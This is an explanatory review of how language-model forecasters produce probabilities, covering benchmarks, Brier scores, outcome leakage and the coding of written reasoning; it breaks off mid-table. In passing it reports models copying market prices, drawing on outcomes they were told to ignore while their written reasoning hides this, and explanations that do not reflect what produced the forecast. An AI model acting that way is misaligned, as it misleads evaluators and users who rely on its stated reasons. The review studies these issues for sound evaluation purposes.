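# Do Language Model Forecasters Reason About Actors or Extrapolate Surface Statistics?

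## What the question asks and how AI forecasters work

A language model forecaster is an AI system that takes a question about a future event, gathers evidence and returns a probability that the event will happen. The event might be the fall of a government, a cut in interest rates or a rise in the number of riots in a country. Statistical forecasting fits a mathematical model to tables of past data. Judgmental forecasting draws on news, reports and experience, and until recently only people could do it. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie et al., 2025) describes a judgmental system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, and several other systems now compete with it.

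There are two broad accounts of how these systems produce their forecasts. In the first, the system builds an *actor model*, which represents who will decide, what those people want and believe, and what constrains them. It then derives the forecast from that model. In the second, the system extends patterns. It may apply a *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in comparable past cases. Or it may follow *surface cues*, which are features of the text, such as its tone, the amount of coverage or a named candidate answer, that move a forecast without any account of why the event would happen.

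For many purposes the difference doesn't matter, because both accounts lead to the same forecast. It matters when someone wants to act on the forecast. A minister considering sanctions against a rival government needs to know whether they will make that government back down. How often governments back down in general is of little use to her, because past cases may not cover her situation.

### One question from start to finish

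A language model can answer a forecasting question directly from what it learned in training. Most competitive systems put a scaffold around the model, a program of prompts, search tools and steps that turns it into a forecasting agent. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form as a loop. The agent starts with the question and the information available on the forecasting date. It chooses an action, such as a search or calculation, adds the result to its working state, and repeats this until it gives a probability.

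Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked one such agent, built by the company FutureSearch, whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. After two minutes, it had started three subagents (separate model runs that each take part of the problem), read 16 websites, and was researching whether an air-cleaning standard could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes, it answered 7%, with four reasons and 212 sources, at a cost of $8. Preseen's rival system gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster, a person with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts, gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question's wording.

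The written reasons for the 7% are of several kinds. Fifty years of failed vaccine work is close to a base rate. That more than 200 viruses cause colds is a fact about biology. That people will not keep using a nasal spray against a mild illness is a small claim about what they want. Any of these could have determined the forecast, and readers cannot tell which did from the text alone. Written reasoning can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the number, and Xu and colleagues warn that coherent reasoning may still end in a conclusion that its own steps do not support.

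Alur and colleagues found that individual runs were unstable. An agent sometimes misses a key piece of information, anchors too strongly on a wrong base rate, or produces an outlier. Their system therefore runs several agents independently, and each agent chooses its next search based on the last result. A plain average of their forecasts proved hard to beat. When the developers asked another model to read all the forecasts and produce a final one, accuracy fell because the model gave too much weight to outliers. They had more success with a supervisor agent that looks for points of disagreement and runs new searches to resolve them, often by looking up a base rate.

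The last step is a statistical correction that pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%, because language models' forecasts are too close to 50%. Alur and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 85% that receives a forecast of 60%. A simple version of the correction multiplies the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by a constant greater than one. With a constant of 1.15, a forecast of 80% becomes 83%. The published probability is therefore an average of several lines of reasoning, adjusted by a formula that uses no information about the question, so someone who reads the reasoning to understand the forecast may find no single argument that corresponds to it.

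The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

- Forecast 80%, and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- Forecast 80%, and the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

A forecaster's score is the mean over many questions, and anyone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. The rule rewards honest forecasts because, if an event's true probability is *q*, the expected score for a forecast *p* is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A good score requires both calibration (events given 80% happen about 80% of the time) and refinement (the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not).

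### How accurate the systems are now

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares bots with professional forecasters on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The two-sided *p*-value was 0.935, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94 times in 100. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Points are a hundred times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A lead of 20 points means giving that outcome roughly 22% more probability, and a lead of 0.26 points means giving it about 0.26% more. But a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and four of the ten professionals,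 ranked individually, finished above every bot.

Results are similar on ForecastBench, a benchmark with a continuous supply of new questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could not statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a *p*-value of 0.41 against the hypothesis of equal accuracy, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. However, the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, and the institute covers the time since then with a statistical extrapolation that it says grows less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally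 discuss and revise them. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute concedes the point about the 2024 date and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

So the best systems are now close to skilled people on questions of this type. Neither comparison shows that they have moved clearly ahead.

### Why a good score leaves the mechanism open

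The Brier score depends only on the forecast probability and the outcome. Two forecasters who submit the same probabilities for the same questions therefore get the same score, even if one studied the current cabinet and the other relied on a tally of what past cabinets did.

Half of the questions in ForecastBench come from prediction platforms, and in the benchmark's tournament the prompt includes the platform's current forecast. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released in February 2025, led the language models on these questions largely by copying. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market figures in the prompt, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly. The traders behind those figures may have thought hard about politicians and generals, in which case GPT-4.5's score reflects the traders'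 reasoning about actors rather than its own.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) extended the analysis to 527 entries on the benchmark as of August 2026. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the price in the prompt. On an index where higher is better and a constant answer of 50% earns 50, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have earned 70.93. Most of the baseline models' apparent skill on market questions therefore came from the price in the prompt.

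However, Dominus points out that a forecast close to a market price does not prove copying. A system may reason independently and arrive near the market price, or it may look up a fresh price through search. The human superforecasters also had the prices, and some of their written explanations mention them.

Counting past cases can also produce accurate forecasts. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (Wang, 2026) compares a set of simple forecasters built for ForecastBench questions on 16 question sets from 2025. One only calculates how often a data series rose over comparable past periods, then blends that frequency with a neutral starting value and a small adjustment. Its mean Brier score was 0.1841, compared with 0.1839 for the best system, which chose among several methods for each question, and 0.2054 for a simplified reproduction of the AIA Forecaster's multi-agent design. All of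 these are fixed programs, so the result is weak evidence of what a current language model can do. But it does show that many of the questions reward extrapolation, including questions on counts of political violence, where the historical frequency did better than the multi-agent design.

Another difficulty is that average scores mostly reflect easy questions. Dominus found that about half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, and on such questions nearly every method gives the same answer. Suppose that an actor model makes a difference on only two questions in a hundred, and that on those two it gives 80% to the true outcome where a base rate gives 30%. The Brier scores on those two questions are 0.04 and 0.49, but the average scores over all hundred differ by only 0.009. The 95% interval around Cassi's measured edge over the market is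 about four times as wide as that difference. Yet those two questions might be the ones for which a government wanted the forecaster.

People who follow the field closely have drawn opposite conclusions from this record, and one of them has changed his mind. In July 2025, de Neufville argued in "Language Models Still Can't Forecast", a post in *Telling the Future*, that the best models could not match the best people on social and political questions. He suspected that they were the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights. In August 2026, de Neufville (2026) wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that this view had probably been right at the time but was no longer true. Models had since solved important open problems in mathematics, bots held five of the top ten places in an ongoing Metaculus tournament, and in his opinion forecasting agents now reason through questions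 as a skilled person does. De Neufville works with Preseen, whose bot took third place in an earlier tournament of the same series.

He explains the improvement by saying that he once overrated hard-to-quantify judgment. People fall back on judgment where full analysis would take too long, he argues, but a machine that does a week's research in half an hour can ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit base rates. This is an argument for the accuracy of AI forecasters, and it fits the view that they extrapolate, only more thoroughly than people can. De Neufville adds that a bare probability is of limited use to a decision maker, who also needs to know why an outcome is likely and what would change it.

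Good Judgment takes the sceptical side, relying on a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US Federal Reserve rate decisions from November 2024 onward. The AI system did about as well as the market. According to its written explanation for the April 2026 meeting, it relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was for a time below 90%. Good Judgment concludes that a system anchored to market prices must move when the market moves, even when the market overreacts. That follows if a system is anchored in this way, but the evidence that this one was comes mainly from its own written explanations. The superforecasters were the most confident before the September meeting and turned out to be right, but a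 single meeting is very little evidence.

### Five routes to the same probability

To find out how a forecaster works, we have to test it in situations where different mechanisms would give different answers. In an invented example, five forecasters all give a 90% chance that a central bank will leave its interest rate unchanged at its meeting next month.

One of them is recalling the outcome. The meeting has already happened, and the supposed forecast is a test run after the event. The model may have seen information about the result in its training data or in a search result with a later date, and both count as leakage. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns that such leakage takes many forms and makes reported results hard to trust. A probability below 100% does not rule out leakage, since language models hedge even when the answer is certain.

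Another forecaster applies a base rate, noting that the bank has left its interest rate alone at nine of its last ten comparable meetings. A third follows surface cues, such as the calm news coverage, the word "unchanged" in most articles, and a market price of 90% quoted in one of them. A copied price counts as a surface cue because it changes the forecast without any account of why the bank would act.

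The fourth uses causal regularities that involve no agents. Energy prices have stopped rising, consumer prices follow after some months, and the interest rate has usually stayed unchanged at the resulting level of inflation. A forecast based on this real causal chain can respond correctly to new economic data, but it treats the bank as a mechanism that responds to inflation automatically.

Only the fifth has an actor model. It represents a committee of seven, four of whom have said they want another quarter's data, and a chair who wants to avoid a split vote before her reappointment. The 90% follows from what these people want and from majority rule.

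In practice, forecasters combine these routes. A forecaster may start from the base rate, adjust it for the inflation data and then consider the chair's position, and different runs of the same system may weight these steps differently. Good human forecasters also start from base rates and adjust for the details of the case, so extrapolation is not in itself a fault. When institutions and incentives are stable, past frequencies already reflect what the actors want, and a forecaster who ignores those frequencies in favour of a vivid story about the chair will usually do worse. Extrapolation fails when the conditions that produced the frequencies have changed, or when the user is about to change them.

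The mechanisms come apart under four kinds of change to the case.

| Mechanism | Removing an article | Renaming the actors | Changing an institution's rules | Changing a leader's incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the outcome | No change, unless the article itself gave the outcome away | Accuracy drops if the names triggered the memory | Little change; the forecast still matches what really happened | Little change, for the same reason |
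| Applying a base rate | No change, unless the article supplied the past cases | No change if the description still picks out the same past cases | No change, unless the forecaster switches to a different set of cases | No change, unless the forecaster switches to a different set of cases |
| Following surface cues | Change that depends on tone and quantity, even if the article has no bearing on causes | Change if the names carry associations | Change that follows the wording of the news, possibly in the wrong direction | Change that follows the wording of the news, possibly in the wrong direction |
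| Causal regularities without agents | Change if the article reported a physical or economic input | No change | Change only if the rule is a link in the causal chain | No change |
| Actor model | Change if the article bore on what an actor wants, believes or can do | Little change if the description keeps their aims and powers | Change in the direction the new rule pushes, if the rule binds | Change in the direction of the new incentive, if the leader is free to follow it |

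No single test can show that a forecaster is using an actor model. A forecast that stays the same when the actors are renamed could come from an actor model, but it could also come from a base rate or a causal chain that involves no actors. If a forecast changes when an article is removed, the forecaster may have lost a fact about the chair's intentions, or just one more mention of the word "unchanged".

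Changes in rules and incentives are more informative, provided that the wording does not give the answer away. A report that the chair now needs the support of a president who wants lower rates will probably also mention rate cuts several times, so a forecaster that follows verbal cues will raise its probability of a cut without reasoning about the chair's incentives. A better test uses an article in which the cues and the incentives point in opposite directions, such as one that mentions cuts often but gives the chair a reason to hold rates steady.

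A forecaster can also imitate an actor model using base rates. With enough data, it could switch from the base rate for all central bank meetings to the rate for meetings before a chair's reappointment, and its answer would then shift much as the fifth forecaster's does. This doesn't work for rules that nobody has tried before, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

An actor model may also be wrong about the actors. The table gives the direction a forecast should move if a mechanism is at work, but a forecast can move in that direction and still miss the outcome. Finally, separate runs of the same system differ, so any observed change has to exceed the noise floor, which is how much the forecast varies when the same prompt is run again.

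## Comparing the forecaster with base rates and trend lines

The simplest test of a forecaster compares its score with that of a rule that uses no information about actors, such as one that gives every question the same probability. A forecaster that cannot beat such a rule has shown no evidence of insight into particular cases. But the comparison is fair only if the forecaster had no access to the outcomes. A model that has memorized the result of a vote will beat any base rate, and its explanation may read like an insightful analysis of the voters.

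### How outcomes leak into a test

The safest way to test a forecaster is to ask it about future events and wait for the outcomes. Because waiting takes months, many researchers run backtests instead, in which they give a model questions that have already resolved and try to restrict it to what people knew on an earlier date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka and colleagues, describes several ways in which information about the outcome can still reach the model.

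Developers publish a cutoff date for a model's training data, but it is only a rough guide, and the model may know about later events. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that November. When researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date and place of the meeting. The researchers acknowledge that it may have guessed, since in October the press had discussed a visit.

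The choice of questions can also give answers away. If a researcher in 2025 reuses a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, a model that knows the question has already resolved can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one data set that Paleka and colleagues checked, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in a way that made forecasting unnecessary.

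Search is a larger problem. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus and collected about 100 pages for each through Google, with the date filter set to the day the question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after that day, and for 41%, a page revealed the answer. Some pages had changed since publication, and others carried a wrong date. For a question on North Korean missiles, the search returned a 2016 article with a box of related stories that mentioned a launch in December 2023. A timeline of US–Iranian conflict ran to 2025 without listing a war, so a model could infer that none had broken out by 2024.

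The leaks improved accuracy enough to make a poor forecaster look excellent. On 93 of these questions, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read pages with strong or complete leaks. It scored 0.244 without any search, so the clean pages hardly helped. The same model also judged which pages leaked, so any misreading could have affected both the judging and the forecasting.

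### Why instructions to forget do not work

Some researchers have tried to make old questions usable for testing forecasters by telling the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this on nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 477 Metaculus questions. Some questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff and the rest after it. Telling the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed only 48% of the performance gap between the two groups.

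Human forecasters scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24, so the models probably didn't do better on the older questions just because those were easier. The researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136, and GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September, scored 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, the two were about equally accurate.

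Reading the model's explanation does not reliably expose the problem. Models trained specifically to reason had larger gaps than the others (0.086 against 0.064), although an audit found no forbidden references in 98.8% of their written reasoning. Sometimes the leak is visible but looks like political analysis. When asked whether any country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified. This explanation covers who decides and what stands in the way, but it relies on events the model had been instructed to ignore.

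Political questions are the worst affected. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because wars and elections are so heavily covered. Memory may matter little on more obscure questions. Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search, in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* The four Claude models among them did slightly worse on questions from before 2025 than on those from mid-2025 onward, whereas strong memory would have made them do better on the older questions.

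### Frozen and dated collections

A better safeguard is to collect the documents before the outcomes exist and let the forecaster search only those. The company FutureSearch did this for Bench to the Future 2, a benchmark it released in April 2026. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, by Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, describes 1,417 questions asked in October 2025 about events up to the end of that year. Each question comes with an average of about 10,100 stored web pages, so different agents can research it under the same conditions months later.

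Freezing the documents controls what a model reads, but not what it learned in training. Claude Opus 4.7, with training data up to January 2026, showed signs of having been trained on the outcomes, so the researchers excluded it, and newer models need to be tested on newer questions. The order of search results can also leak information about later events. El Lahib and colleagues note that the first edition of the benchmark ranked its stored pages using live Google results, which reflect what later became important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the virology institute that became famous during the pandemic.

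Where no frozen collection exists, researchers can date documents more strictly. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, dated 17.4 million news articles by the day a web crawler fetched them, because the publishers' own dates ranged from 1995 to 2029. *OracleProto* (2026) instead filters search results by the dates of the facts in them. In a sample of 10,000 results that had passed the filter, 137 (1.37%) still stated a fact from after the cutoff date. If such leaks were spread at random, an agent that read 50 results would encounter at least one about half the time, though many of the leaks would have no bearing on its question.

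### The score of a constant forecast

Suppose that a share *b* of the questions in a test resolve yes, and that a rule answers *b* every time. Its squared error is (1 − *b*)² on the questions that resolve yes and *b*² on the others, so its average score is

*b*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *b*)*b*² = *b*(1 − *b*).

A Brier score means little unless one knows the share of questions that resolved yes. If 15% did, always answering 15% scores 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. If half did, always answering 50% scores 0.25. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, reported a score of 0.1352 for OpenAI's o3 on 334 Metaculus questions and compared it with the 0.25 from always answering 50%. If only 16% of those questions had resolved yes, always answering 16% would have done as well as o3. The usual share on Metaculus is about 30%, and always answering 30% would then score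 0.21, so o3 probably did beat the base rate, though by less than the comparison with 0.25 suggests.

Lu and Zhang found that a constant forecast beat their language model forecasters. They selected 500 resolved questions from ForecastBench, 15% of which had resolved yes, and built the forecasters around two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Hermes-3-8B, which are far weaker than the leading systems.

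| Forecaster | Brier score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.074 | not reported |
| Constant 15% | 0.127 | 15% |
| Qwen, no news | 0.159 | 33% |
| Qwen, with news and a prompt stressing base rates | 0.184 | 39% |
| Hermes, no news | 0.192 | 42% |
| Hermes, with news | 0.226 | 48% |
| Qwen, with news | 0.250 | 49% |

The constant has an unfair advantage because nobody knew beforehand that the share would be 15%. But a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.15, which is still better than all five.

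The models lost mainly because they expected far too much to happen. Qwen with news gave an average forecast of 49%, which is 34 points too high, and that error alone contributes 0.34² ≈ 0.116 to its score of 0.250. News made it worse. The average forecast was 20% where no article passed the relevance filter and 46% where three to five did. The amount of coverage seems to have acted as a surface cue, at least in these small models with unaltered news. (The same researchers also planted false articles, a test that belongs with other changes to the evidence.)

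Even so, for a pair of events in which only one happened, Qwen with news assigned the higher probability to that event about 72% of the time. So a forecaster whose probabilities are too high or too low overall can score worse than a constant prediction and still provide useful information about individual cases.

Larger models do better, even without search. In the Polymarket test, Li, Li and Cong found that the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on the newer questions, better than the constant's 0.216. Qwen2.5-32B, at 0.210, was statistically level with the constant, and the 7B version, at 0.234, was worse. The newer questions began in mid-2025, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data ran to January 2026, so it may have seen some of the answers. Even so, it did no better than 0.189.

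The Claude models also tended to miss on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.75 between their squared errors. Li, Li and Cong consider this consistent with a shared habit of hedging toward the base rate. But we would expect the same pattern if surprising events made all forecasters wrong at once, so it is weak evidence about how the models forecast.

### Calibration and refinement

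The Brier score can be split into parts that separate these two kinds of success. To do so, researchers sort the forecasts into bins, often ten, by probability. Let *N* be the number of forecasts, *n*ₖ the number in bin *k*, *f*ₖ their average, *o*ₖ the share of events in that bin that happened, and *b* the overall share. Then, approximately,

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

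The first term is calibration error, and the second is refinement, which grows as event frequencies differ more between bins. The last is the score of the constant forecast. A forecaster beats the constant forecast when its refinement exceeds its calibration error.

Paleka and colleagues give an example in which calibration alone misleads. One hundred cardinals enter a conclave, and one of them will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated and of no use. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One in five of the favourites won, not one in ten, so this forecaster is less well calibrated. The formula shows why the second forecast is nevertheless better:

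- 1% for everyone: 0 − 0 + 0.0099 = 0.0099.
- Five favourites: 0.0005 − 0.0019 + 0.0099 = 0.0085.

Liptay and colleagues tested four models as agents on Bench to the Future 2, using a short prompt with no advice on forecasting. Each model could search and read the stored pages for up to ten rounds.

| Agent | Brier score | Calibration error (lower is better) | Refinement (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
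| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

Grok 4.20 had the best calibration and the worst refinement. Its forecasts were much worse than Opus's at separating events that happened from events that didn't. Technical failures left it with 1,300 questions. Liptay and colleagues compare it to a meteorologist in London who always forecasts the city's base rate for rain and never looks at the radar. They exaggerate, since such a meteorologist would have no refinement at all and Grok had some.

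These figures also give the score of a constant forecast. Rearranging the formula for Opus gives 0.131 − 0.005 + 0.073 = 0.199, and the other three agents give values from 0.198 to 0.201. A constant forecast scores 0.20 when about 28% of questions resolve yes. The questions come from a larger set that Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) generated with AI agents in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. In that set, 436 of the 1,494 questions with a valid outcome resolved yes. That share is 29.2%, close to 28%, and gives a constant forecast a score of 0.207. FutureSearch later removed 82 unsuitable questions, which may have lowered the share, and sorting forecasts into bins makes the formula slightly inexact.

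All four agents therefore beat the constant forecast. Opus 4.6's error was about a third lower than the constant's, and Grok 4.20's was about a sixth lower. A stronger forecaster that FutureSearch built for comparison scored 0.119 on 1,367 of the questions.

Part of the agents' lead came from research. When the models could not search and had to rely on another system's summaries, Opus 4.6's score worsened from 0.131 to 0.153. Grok's refinement rose from 0.039 to 0.056, but its calibration got worse. Grok had apparently stayed close to the base rate partly because its own searches found too little. Refinement therefore measures how much useful information reaches the forecast, whether the information concerns a minister's motives or the date of a scheduled vote.

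### Trend lines and market prices

For questions about a data series, a constant forecast is too weak a baseline. Paleka and colleagues counted 6,402 ForecastBench questions, 3,220 of them from a database of political violence, and found that the data-series questions followed a few templates. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that some prediction-market questions are of the same kind, such as those on casualties in a continuing war or the price of a commodity on a given date.

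A trend line makes a better comparison there. Suppose that oil costs $80 a barrel, and that its monthly changes have averaged zero with a standard deviation of $6. If the changes follow a normal curve, $85 is (85 − 80)/6 = 0.83 standard deviations above the current price, so the chance of a price above $85 in a month is about 20%. If the price has been rising by $3 a month, the same calculation starts from $83 and gives about 37%. It uses no information about what oil ministers want. The historical frequencies that Wang found so hard to beat on ForecastBench work similarly. A language model that beats the constant on such questions may only have extrapolated the trend.

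Market prices are harder to beat, but losing to them does not show that a forecaster lacks an actor model, because the prices may already reflect traders' reasoning about actors. The date of the price also matters. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares models that cannot search with the last market price before each model's training cutoff, because the final price reflects later news. Dominus calculated that the prices in ForecastBench's prompts scored 0.0843, while prices ten days later, when the forecasts were due, scored 0.0767.

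A system that is given the market price can forecast better than the price alone. On one subset of ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues report a score of 0.075 for the AIA Forecaster with the price and 0.096 for the market alone (lower is better). The best earlier language model had scored 0.109 with the price in its prompt. The AIA Forecaster therefore had information or made corrections that the price did not reflect, but these could as easily have come from better statistics as from a better understanding of the actors.

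### Base rates for classes of events

A forecaster can beat the overall base rate by choosing a good base rate for each class of event. Suppose that 5% of the questions in one half of a test resolve yes, and 50% in the other half, because the halves contain different classes of event. Overall, 27.5% resolve yes and a constant forecast at that rate scores 0.199, almost the same as on Bench to the Future 2. A rule that identifies each question's class and forecasts 5% or 50% scores (0.0475 + 0.25)/2 = 0.149, slightly better than GPT-5.4's 0.151 on the benchmark. The rule has perfect calibration and substantial refinement, but uses no knowledge of any actor.

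The classes in this example are invented, but real question sets contain similar ones. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a question asked whether a plan announced by a large institution would happen within three months, the answer was almost always no. A forecaster that has learned this pattern will appear to understand the European Union's intentions, but it may only have learned that large institutions often miss their deadlines.

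Results from the prediction market Kalshi show how much even crude reference classes can matter. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models without search on 300 questions, of which 40% resolved yes. Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat a constant forecast of 40%, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.24 (lower is better). But the share of yes outcomes varied widely by topic, from 12.5% in finance to 60% for questions about companies. A rule that gave each question its topic's share would have scored about 0.224, slightly better than Opus 4.5. This rule benefits from hindsight, and some topics contain only a handful of questions, so its small lead means little. Still, it shows that a rough sense of which topics produce more yes outcomes would have been enough to beat the constant forecast by as much as Opus 4.5 did.

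The other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433, but at least one of those scores, GPT-5.2's, is doubtful. Only one of its 300 forecasts was below 50%. The prompt asked for a yes or no answer and then the probability of yes, but GPT-5.2 may have given its confidence in whichever answer it chose. If so, its confident "no" answers were scored as if they were confident "yes" answers.

Evaluators can make the comparison stricter by fixing the classes in advance, estimating each class's rate from earlier questions and scoring those rates as forecasts on the new ones. A forecaster that beats them is using information beyond the classes, but that information may still come from narrower base rates, better searches or causal regularities that don't involve agents. A forecaster can also win clearly and still make serious mistakes about the actors. When expert forecasters reviewed the Opus 4.6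 agent's weakest forecasts on Bench to the Future 2, they found cases where it had misjudged what leaders wanted or whether those leaders would do as they said.

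## Reading the written reasoning for actors and incentives

The reviewers found these mistakes by reading what the agent had written. A forecasting agent leaves a record of its searches, the pages it opened and its working notes, and it writes a final explanation with its probability. A reader can check both for signs of an actor model. This requires no new forecasts, and it can show in detail where a forecaster went wrong about a particular government or union. It cannot establish that the written reasoning produced the probability, which takes experiments that add or remove evidence.

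### How researchers code a text

Researchers compare hundreds of texts by coding them. They list categories, and a person or a language model then rates how strongly each category applies to each text.

The categories can come from theory. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) took sixty patterns of good and bad reasoning from research on human judgment. For about $400, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o mark each pattern as absent, partly present or clearly present in 55,463 explanations that people had written for a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. Categories can also come from the texts themselves. For *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026), researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to list common errors in a set of traces, then refined the list by reading some of the traces. The list applies to both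 right and wrong answers, so researchers can use it to find right answers that rest on faulty reasoning.

Causal reasoning is too broad a category to show whether a forecaster is reasoning about actors. Karvetski and colleagues found causal reasoning in 77% of the human explanations and statistical reasoning in only 19%. But a text that derives inflation from energy prices is as causal as one that derives a president's decision from the fear of losing office. A coder looking for an actor model would have to mark separately whether the text names the person or body that decides, gives them a motive, names a constraint on them, and adjusts the forecast accordingly.

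The coder should also not know the outcome. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), the language model GLM-5.2 labelled 1,456 explanations of football forecasts without seeing the results, the forecasters' scores or the names of the models that wrote the explanations. Human coders also tend to favor long texts. In the tournament that Karvetski and colleagues studied, people's ratings of explanations correlated at 0.62 with length (the square root of the word count), although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts.

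Language models are not fully reliable coders either. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed on the sixty patterns with a kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When GPT-4o marked the patterns one at a time instead of all together, only 59.6% of its marks stayed the same. Broader ratings may be easier to agree on. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a model rated the reasoning behind forecasts on five general qualities, such as the choice of sources and how well the reasoning fit the probability. Human raters working blind on 170 of the forecasts differed from it by less than half a point on average, out of a maximum of four.

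Even a perfect coder could establish only that a text mentions something. *LLM-SoccerArena* explicitly warns that its labels do not show what influenced the forecast. Mentions also depend on how much a model writes. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which compares human and model estimates of risk, a GPT model used each of 11 reasoning patterns more often than human experts did, by 26 percentage points on average, but its explanations were also about three times as long. After controlling for the task and for which group made the estimate, the researchers found that the 11 patterns together accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the estimates.

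The prompt can also affect whether actors appear in the written reasoning. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, uses a prompt that instructs the model to lay out "the actors and their incentives" for each part of a question. The resulting texts will mention actors even if the model took its probability from a base rate, so a reader needs the prompt as well as the answer to interpret the reasoning.

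Coding does carry some information about accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues combined their marks into a single quality score, which had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season. The score was mostly useful for spotting bad forecasts and did little to separate excellent ones from decent ones. They sorted the forecasts by quality score and compared their accuracy with that of other people's recent forecasts on the same question. Within the lowest third, the average Brier score improved by 0.09 from the bottom group to the top one, but by only 0.01 in the middle third and 0.02 in the highest. Humans wrote these explanations, and the score may be less useful for spotting bad forecasts by language models, which write fluently even when the forecast is poor.

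### What FutureSearch's coding found

Liptay and colleagues coded the final explanations from Bench to the Future 2 using ten dimensions of good forecasting. The list comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist whose research on forecasting tournaments identified the first superforecasters. In a randomized trial, training people in these dimensions improved their accuracy by 6–12%. Two dimensions concern actors fairly directly. "Know power players" covers the people who make the decisions, and "norms and protocols" covers the rules and routines of their institutions. "Comparison classes" are the sets of past cases a forecaster uses to get a base rate. In a "pre-mortem", the forecaster considers how the forecast would most likely turn out to be wrong.

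Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked the ten dimensions by prominence in each explanation. The table shows the share of explanations in which each dimension ranked in the top three. The "stronger agent" is FutureSearch's own system, which uses methods such as averaging several runs, supplying forecasts on related questions and correcting for past miscalibration.

| Dimension | Stronger agent | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
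|---|---|---|---|---|
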